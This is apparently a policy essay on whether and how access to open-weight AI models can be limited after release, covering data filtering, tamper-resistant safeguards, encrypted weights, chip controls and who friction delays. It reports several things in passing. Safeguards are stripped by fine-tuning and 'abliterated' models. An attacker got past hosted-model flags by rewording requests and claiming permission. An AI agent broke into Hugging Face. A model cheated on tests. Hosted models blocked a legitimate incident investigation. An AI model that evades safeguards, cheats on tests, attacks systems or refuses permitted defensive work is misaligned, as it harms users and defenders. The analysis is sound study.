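| Encrypted weights with expiring keys | No effect | Developer can end access, unless the weights leak |
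| Controls in chips | Could block it on new machines | Could block it on new machines |

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a developer removes texts about a dangerous subject before training, every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge, including copies that users later rename or compress. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

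Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and accepts any document with fewer than two of them. About 92 per cent of the main training documents passed this stage. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 examples, then classifies the rest by meaning. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. For the most heavily filtered model, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the blocklist flagged. This removed a lot of harmless biology, but the model's scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

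The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using multiple-choice questions that specialists had written to be harmless but close to weapons-related biology. Many of the original questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer would get 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore also used a subset that excluded questions other models could answer from the options alone.

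The researchers then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training had lasted.

Ten thousand steps is still not very many. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think finding good text to train on may be harder, since the question set and text collection they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether this would hold anyone back for long.

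The tenfold advantage is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested two of the models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the advantage could vanish or reverse. Their runs were short, and they limit this conclusion to those runs.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example in a scientific paper or through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, added after training, could prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood a test that combined retraining with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if people can find the information by searching, the model adds little. That argument seems less convincing for non-experts, who might find a paper and not understand it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of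 whether a large model without knowledge of a subject can use such sources as well as one with it.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to keep a model from learning precise scientific knowledge, which would come from a small share of its training documents. It has not reliably prevented abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

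Filtering out only part of the training text on a subject may achieve nothing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving the material is much weaker than removing it, because a model can learn the same facts from what remains.

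Researchers are working on more precise ways to keep risky knowledge out of released models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is about filtering training data by token. One reason to do this is that dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents wastes good text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training the risky knowledge into a chosen part of the weights, which the developer can remove before release. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated this kind of separation only at small scale.

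### Training safeguards to survive retraining

Developers add most safeguards after a model's main training, by teaching it to refuse certain requests or trying to make it forget a subject. The knowledge usually remains in the weights, so further training can make it accessible again. Some researchers have therefore tried to design safeguards that survive such training.

Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing such defences often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that designers train a defence against a narrow set of attacks, while outside testers try different ones. Longer-lasting defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

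*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that none withstood all nine. Five of the models were versions of a Llama model with added defences. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 in its worst case.

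These figures come from the most successful of many attempts, so they overstate what a casual attacker would achieve. They are still the right ones for judging public access, because one skilled person can publish an altered copy for everyone else. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. But they think it is far too early to dismiss this research and want developers to invest more in it.

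*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2025, names filtering the training data and audits in which testers have full access to the model as two of the most important methods. It is much less positive about safeguards trained to resist tampering, which people could undo in minutes with dozens of examples. Separate filters that developers ship alongside a model are trivial to switch off, but the institute still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. The institute's researchers helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so its high opinion of filtering training data is not independent evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes this filtering as a state-of-the-art method, again relying largely on the tenfold result.

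Filtering makes it harder for non-experts to get dangerous help from a model, because removing the model's refusals does not automatically give it knowledge it never had. But if one skilled team retrains the model to add that knowledge and publishes the result, everyone else can download it.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can assume that someone will remove a model's safeguards, and can test what the model could then do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists the model as having no tamper-resistant safeguards, so the decision to release it depended heavily on the test.

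Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills, access to specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers made private versions of the model that almost never refused a request, then trained them further in biology and hacking.

They compared the results with those of o3, a model that OpenAI hosts and had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of the four main biology tests and below it on the other three. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally overall. In hacking, gpt-oss did no better than o3, and neither could complete a simulated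 network attack without hints.

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but a retrained version beat the human expert baseline. A developer that measured only refusals would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. But OpenAI did not publish the scores that would count as High, so outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came.

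Few developers have published anything similar. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without comparable evaluations. Before releasing its Inkling models in 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines retrained versions of them to comply with harmful requests. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions offered no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models already provided. This test was less demanding than OpenAI's, because OpenAI also tried to increase its model's dangerous abilities.

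Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each release with models that are already public can allow small increases in dangerous ability to add up to a dangerous level, even if no single release stands out. If each new model exceeded the last by 5 per cent on some measure of dangerous ability, ten releases would raise it by 63 per cent. A worst-case test also covers only the methods and tools the testers tried, and someone may later find a way to make the model more capable.

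### Encrypted weights with expiring keys

A developer could keep the power to withdraw a model by publishing its weights in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues describe "hardware locking", which ties a model to specific, secure hardware, and Tse and colleagues describe chips that manage the decryption keys. A system that combined these ideas could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the file. Anyone can copy it, but nobody can run it without a key.
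2. The user's computer has a chip with a sealed area that even the owner cannot read. The chip proves to a key server that it is genuine and is running approved software.
3. The server sends a key that works only on that chip and expires on a set date.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and runs the model. The user receives the answers but never the weights.
5. Before the key expires, the chip requests a new one. To withdraw the model, the developer stops issuing keys.

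How long each key lasts determines how quickly a withdrawal takes effect. If keys last 30 days and users renew them at different times, about half the users lose access within 15 days and the rest within 30. Daily keys would work faster, but people with unreliable internet connections would keep losing access to a model they were entitled to use. The chip would also need a clock that its owner could not change.

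This falls between an open-weight model and a hosted one. People could run the model on their own machines without sending anyone their questions, while the developer could decide who had access and end it later. But users would lose much of what makes open weights valuable, because they could not examine the weights and could compress or retrain the model only if the developer allowed it. Casper and colleagues say that such a release is not open-weight in the usual sense and treat it as a possible step toward an open-weight release.

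The main danger is that an owner extracts the decrypted weights from the chip and leaks them. If ten million people had licensed machines and one in a million could do this, about ten of them could, and one leak would be enough. The file would then spread like any other, and the developer could no longer cut off access by withholding keys. A hosted model is safer in this respect because its weights are in a few guarded data centres instead of millions of homes.

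Neither approach is ready for the strongest models. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this kind of encryption at that scale. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful only for niche applications, partly because smaller developers may not be able to afford the specialised equipment. Users who disliked the restrictions could also choose a rival's unrestricted weights, so a developer would have little commercial reason to adopt either approach first.

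Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would remove the need for a sealed chip. The developer would publish an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt users' requests in a form the model could process. Users would have to send every request through the developer's service, so the developer could refuse any of them. Current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

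### Keeping part of the model on a server

A developer can also publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on a server. The user's machine does part of the work for each token, sends the intermediate result to the server and waits for a reply. Shutting down the server then disables every copy.

This is slow because the user's computer has to wait for each exchange. If the exchange for each token takes 50 milliseconds, the model can write at most 20 tokens a second, however fast the computer is. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers. In research on small models, they have easily reconstructed small hidden parts, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this.

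Hosted fine-tuning, which is already available, lets customers retrain a model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service under the name Tinker, argues that this approach provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the company monitor use and revoke access. The company also acknowledges that customers who can retrain a model can do more harm with it than those who can only send requests. Customers have to send their data to the company, whereas encrypted local weights let them keep it on their own machines.

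A developer can host a model for a trial period before releasing its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, which helped write their framework, released GLM-5.3 in 2026. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, it could have withdrawn the model completely.

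Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Without encryption, this would depend on every user keeping the file secret. When Meta gave researchers the first LLaMA, the weights leaked within a week.

### Controls in the chip

A model needs a processor to run, so the processor could enforce the restriction. Under proposals such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a chip would check what it runs or need its licence renewed to keep working. Bills in the US Congress would add location checks.

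A location check could help show that a chip had left the country where its buyer was supposed to keep it. It would not show which model the chip was running, so it could not stop an American from using a withdrawn model at home.

A renewable licence could stop a chip from working at all, which is far too blunt for a home computer. The owner would also lose the use of the graphics chip for games, video and permitted models because of one forbidden file.

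To block only a particular model, the chip would have to recognise it. A list of forbidden files would miss altered copies, just as a hash search on a download site does. A list of approved files would be harder to evade, but it would block every model that a student or hobbyist made without permission. The chip would also have to distinguish AI models from games and scientific programs, which use much of the same arithmetic. Otherwise someone could run an unapproved model as an ordinary program.

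Chip controls look more practical for very large models, because hosts need data-centre chips to run them, and a few manufacturers sell those chips to a limited number of companies. The controls might restrict foreign hosts that ignore American law but depend on American hardware. They would not affect chips sold before the controls existed, or chips from manufacturers outside the scheme.

### The computers people already own

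Household computers are a much harder problem. NVIDIA counts more than 150 million of its graphics chips in local machines, a figure that excludes Apple's and AMD's chips, and no government can replace them by decree. Many of these machines can run small models, which pressure on hosting companies cannot keep out of people's homes.

Suppose that every new graphics chip had effective controls from next year and that owners retired a tenth of the remaining old ones each year. Of 150 million uncontrolled chips, about 89 million would still be in use after five years and 52 million after ten. The real decline could be slower, because people who wanted unrestricted AI would have a reason to keep their old machines or buy used ones.

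A government could offer to buy the old chips. Buying 150 million at an average of $500 each would cost $75 billion, and the owners most determined to keep using a withdrawn model would be the least likely to sell. NVIDIA could instead add a check to the software that operates its existing cards, but owners could refuse the update or go back to an earlier version.

The controls would cover all new machines only if every major chip maker took part, including those in China. If one stayed out, its products would be the obvious choice for anyone who objected to the controls. As hardware improved, the controls would gradually become more effective if future models needed more memory than old machines had. But the old machines could still run any withdrawn model that already ran on them.

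### Objections to a remote off switch

Even controls that worked as intended would give someone power over other people's computers. A key server is less intrusive than a hosted chatbot because it does not need to receive users' prompts. But its operator could learn which chips were using which model and when they renewed their keys, and internet addresses would suggest where the owners were. To protect privacy, a server might confirm that a chip is genuine without identifying its owner, but the developer then could not cut off one abusive user without cutting off everyone else.

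Buyers would pay for the extra security whether or not they used AI, and graphics cards are already expensive. The added cost per chip might be small once manufacturers had spread the design cost over millions of units. A company would still have to run the key servers for as long as people used the hardware, and if it failed, models that had been working could stop running.

A security flaw that exposed the weights would make the model permanently public, because designers could not retrieve leaked weights. An attacker who took over the key server could also switch off models that businesses depended on. Designers could limit that damage by making an expired key disable only one model, not the whole computer.

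Governments and companies could also use a key server to cut off access for reasons unrelated to safety. An order like the one that led Anthropic to suspend two hosted models in June 2026 could also cut off models running on people's own machines. An authoritarian government could demand the same power over a model that activists used, and a company could stop issuing keys to force customers to buy a newer version.

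Withdrawal could require approval from several independent bodies, preferably in different countries. This would make withdrawal harder to abuse, but it would also delay the response to a dangerous model, and any country with enough votes to block a decision could keep the model running.

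## What is gained by access limits that cannot be complete?

A restriction that leaves copies in circulation can still reduce harm. Some people give up on getting the model, and others get it later, which gives defenders time to prepare. How much this helps depends on whether the people who give up or are delayed are the ones who would have done the damage.

### Who gives up

The argument for friction is that many people who misuse a model put little effort into it. Someone who makes a fake nude image of a classmate because an app offers the feature may not bother once the app is gone. Others would keep trying but lack the skill to get past the obstacle. The piracy studies found that many people pirated less when dozens of sites closed at once.

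Police action against cybercrime gives some idea of how friction affects people with a stronger motive. Since 2024, the international police effort Operation Endgame has repeatedly shut down services that criminals use to break into computers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, notes that many came back, including SystemBC within three months, Bumblebee within about five and DanaBot within six. But the security company Proofpoint found that customers had to spend time rebuilding their methods around other products, and that sellers became more careful about whom they dealt with. Uren compares the police work to mowing a lawn, and a restriction on AI models would need the same upkeep.

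AI already lets people with little skill do serious damage. Researchers at OALABS studied a young man in Addis Ababa who used AI to break into at least 14 companies. According to Uren, he often typed vague instructions and left the AI to find weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. The researchers learned his name because he edited his CV on a hacked server he was using to launch attacks.

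He seems to be the kind of attacker that friction should stop, but hiding every open-weight model would not have affected him, because he was using hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, they flagged his requests ten times, and each time he reworded the request and stressed that he had permission.

Limiting access to open-weight models is therefore more useful when hosted models are hard to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

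### The adaptation period

Dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in a hosted model from a leading company and later in a model anyone can download. The time between the two is an adaptation period, when defenders can use the new ability before it spreads widely.

Anthropic tried to use such a period in April 2026. It had found that Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks by itself, so it gave the model only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks.

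Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind private ones in hacking ability. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, scored as well as the best private models had six to seven months earlier. The other estimates in the table come from Britain's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and Lyptus Research. The Decoder describes Lyptus's work in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

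| Estimate | Open-weight models compared | Lag in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the higher figure in October doesn't show that the gap has widened. It does suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview, which appeared in April. A lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3, launched in August, level with private models from January or February. Tests by the security company Irregular gave a similar result. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its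 way to correct answers* (2026). Private models had begun to make that kind of progress with GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

Half a year is a short time to prepare, and many defenders don't even get that. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking, and that nobody can predict who will be attacked next. A hospital outside that group has to wait until an open-weight model has the same hacking ability, and attackers get that model at the same time.

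Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. The fix can also help attackers, because programmers often publish it in the program's source code before it reaches users. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only about two weeks while it trialled the model with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That may be long enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but thousands of organisations can't test and install updates in that time.

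The longer gap of several months exists because open-weight developers are behind, not because a government imposed it. Restricting a model after release can extend that gap only for people who depend on hosts and download sites. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that export controls gain time at best, so their value depends on what a country does with that time. The same is true of restrictions on published models.

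### How soon another model takes its place

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it was then the best open-weight model at hacking. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and CAISI found that K3 was better. If a government had removed every copy of GLM-5.2 on its release day, attackers would have waited about six weeks for something stronger. GLM-5.3 followed in August. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reports scores of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, 32 for Kimi K3 and 54 for GLM-5.3.

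Models without safeguards are just as easy to replace. CBS News found more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a common label for models altered to stop refusing requests.

Two models that look equal overall can differ a lot in one dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitBench. When American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best private models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. Withdrawing the only open-weight model with an unusual skill could therefore gain more time than its general scores suggest, though only until another developer matched that skill.

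A restriction would hardly affect skilled attackers. Uren thinks keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle and would put the effort into better security instead. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. That would remove much of the difficulty that a restriction creates for unskilled customers, who would only need to find a seller and pay.

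Such a market might still be a weaker source than a public website, because the police could shut down its servers, as they do with other criminal services in Operation Endgame. Competent criminals are also still in short supply. A specialist quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that criminals wanted to use AI for crime on a much larger scale but did not yet have the skill.

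### What defenders lose

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. It left a record of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to investigate with hosted models, but the models blocked the work because the record was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The disclosure doesn't name the models, but CBS News says they included Claude Opus and Fable.

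Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a model ready that they can run themselves, but says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The incident is weaker evidence against limiting the general public's access than against a complete ban, because Hugging Face has its own servers and expert staff. Removing GLM-5.2 only from popular apps and public hosts would not have affected Hugging Face's copy, but a law against possessing the model would have, unless it exempted defenders. Hosting companies could also set up an emergency service for verified investigators, which would solve the problem without open weights.

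Small organisations are harder to provide for. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and that local open models may be the only affordable way to check so many for phishing and intrusions. Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. If so, giving both the same model at the same time helps the gang more at first. The hospital benefits only if someone turns the model into a product that its staff can install.

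### A model of who is delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) puts these arguments into a mathematical model of a developer deciding whether to release an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The model includes skilled attackers, unskilled opportunists, and defenders spread across many organisations.

If the developer withholds the system, skilled attackers and defenders look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the system's answers or wait for a rival's release. Skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's starting values for these rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, so attackers wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. Whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D, as it is here, withholding delays defenders more than the skilled attackers it was aimed at.

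That alone doesn't make release the better choice, because opportunists have few substitutes and would gain almost the full benefit of the system. The comparison therefore also includes the harm they would do, the protection defenders would provide, and the other benefits of wide access, such as privacy and competition. It also includes the expected loss from copies that nobody can recall, counted once.

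In the simplest version, controlled access stops being preferable when skilled attackers find substitutes faster than a threshold rate:

**λ_S\* = ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)**

Here ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less future effects count than present ones. To find θ, suppose that skilled attackers would never find a substitute. Then θ is the yearly advantage of controlled access over release, divided by the yearly harm that those attackers would do with the system.

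Greater harm from irreversibility raises θ and therefore the threshold. If θ reaches 1, there is no threshold, and controlled access is better however quickly skilled attackers find substitutes, because the harm from opportunists and the permanent risk together outweigh everything gained by release. If θ is zero or less, release is always at least as good as controlled access.

Commey also considers a case in which the skilled attackers already have an equivalent system. Withholding no longer affects them, so release is better if:

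**access benefits + added protection − opportunists' harm > ρ × cost of irreversibility**

The first three terms are yearly amounts. This case is the closest to that of a model that is already public, except that once the weights are out, the developer has taken the loss from irreversibility, and a later restriction cannot recover it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year release brings 5 units of access benefits and 10 of added protection, while opportunists do 9 units of harm. The net gain is 6 units a year. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, a permanent gain of that size is worth about 17 units today (6 ÷ 0.35). If the loss from irreversibility is 20 units, the developer should withhold the system.

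Now suppose the developer released it anyway. The 20 units are lost whatever happens next, so a restriction that ended all access for opportunists and defenders would make things worse by 6 units a year. A more selective restriction could still be worthwhile. If it prevented 8 of the 9 units of harm and gave up only 3 units of protection and 2 of other benefits, the net gain would be 3 units a year. So the case for restricting a published model depends on stopping opportunists while letting most defenders keep their access.

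Commey compared four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Each was best under some assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18 per cent of 2,048 combinations of assumed values. That share was 38 per cent when opportunistic misuse was in the highest quarter of its range and 2.5 per cent when it was in the lowest. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access was best in 32 per cent of combinations. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that controlled access is the best policy.

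None of the inputs comes from measurement. Commey says nobody has measured, among other things, the harm done by attackers who could act only because a public release made it easy. MacCarthy and Peng also lack this figure in their dispute over a ban.

### Can governments wait for the first serious harm?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that people worried about open-weight AI should not put political effort into an early ban. He reasons that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He thinks early action is worth pushing for only when the first warning would come too late, as it might with a superintelligent AI that hid its intentions until it could take control.

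Alexander thinks criminal hacking does not meet that test. Attacks might cause billions of dollars in damage, but governments would ban open-weight models long before the internet collapsed. Or defenders might use the same models well enough to prevent the damage, in which case a ban would have been a mistake.

Alexander extends the argument to biological attacks. Most such attackers have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. AI would presumably make attackers twice as effective before making them a thousand times as effective. Someone might then kill two people with anthrax letters instead of one, and governments would panic and ban the models.

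The prediction about politics is plausible, but the essay doesn't discuss the copies people already have. A ban after the first serious attack could stop companies from publishing stronger models, at least in the countries that enforced it, and could make hosts and download sites drop existing ones. But it could not remove the copies people had already saved, including copies of the model used in the attack. Waiting for an attack before imposing a ban is therefore safe only if society can live permanently with the strongest model published before the ban.

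A published model can also become more dangerous after a ban. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design, to make GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Few groups could match Z.ai's work, but a ban on new releases wouldn't stop a group with a saved copy from trying. Even an unchanged model can do more if its user spends more on computing. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human about 3 hours when researchers let it use two million tokens, and tasks that take more than 10 hours when they let it use ten million.

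The warning might also be hard to recognise. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems, it didn't know which model had carried it out. OpenAI later revealed that its own systems were responsible. If the attacker had used an open-weight model on a private machine, no company would have had records to disclose, and investigators might never have learned that AI was involved.

Even a government that wanted to act quickly might have to pass a new law. Stout notes that the US president's emergency economic powers do not cover "informational materials", and that courts used this exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

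Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument to his position is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the point when AI doubles an attacker's effectiveness and the point when AI multiplies it a thousandfold. In that case, the first warning would be a catastrophe. He thinks AI will more likely make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm governments first in any case.

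Any estimate of how long that interval would last is a guess. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Lyptus Research found that AI's hacking ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, nine doublings would take a little over four years, but nobody knows whether biological attacks would follow the same trend. Four years might well pass without an attack that investigators could trace to AI.

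His reply about hacking is only partly convincing. A wave of AI-assisted hacking could lead to a ban on models that are good at hacking while leaving models with dangerous biological knowledge available. The ban would protect against biological attacks only if it also covered those models and came before anyone published one that could seriously help an attacker. Governments could reduce the risk of acting too late by deciding, before any disaster, which test results would stop a release.

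### Which harms respond to friction

Access limits should help most against sexual images of children and fake nude images of real people. There are many offenders, they need little skill, and each one who gives up means fewer victims. A restriction that stopped only half of them would still be well worth having, and defenders and lawful users would lose very little. The main weakness is that image models are small enough to run at home, so a restriction would mostly stop people who don't already have a copy. Nobody seems to have measured how many such people there are.

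Restricting access in the same way to prevent hacking can do more harm than good. It might stop some unskilled criminals, but skilled groups, which cause much of the damage, would keep their copies, and small organisations could lose a cheap means of defence. Delaying misuse is more useful for hacking than for abusive images, because a patch that users install in time permanently fixes the flaw it targets.

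A single successful attack with a contagious pathogen might cause a catastrophe. Making the model harder to get could still lower the chance of such an attack, especially if the model's main danger is that it helps novices. But the people who still got it would be the most determined and capable, so stopping 90% of would-be attackers could reduce the danger by much less than 90%. Delaying attackers also helps less than it does with hacking, because vaccines and other defences can take years to develop. For this kind of harm, what a developer removes or tests for before release matters far more than anything a government can do about the copies afterwards.
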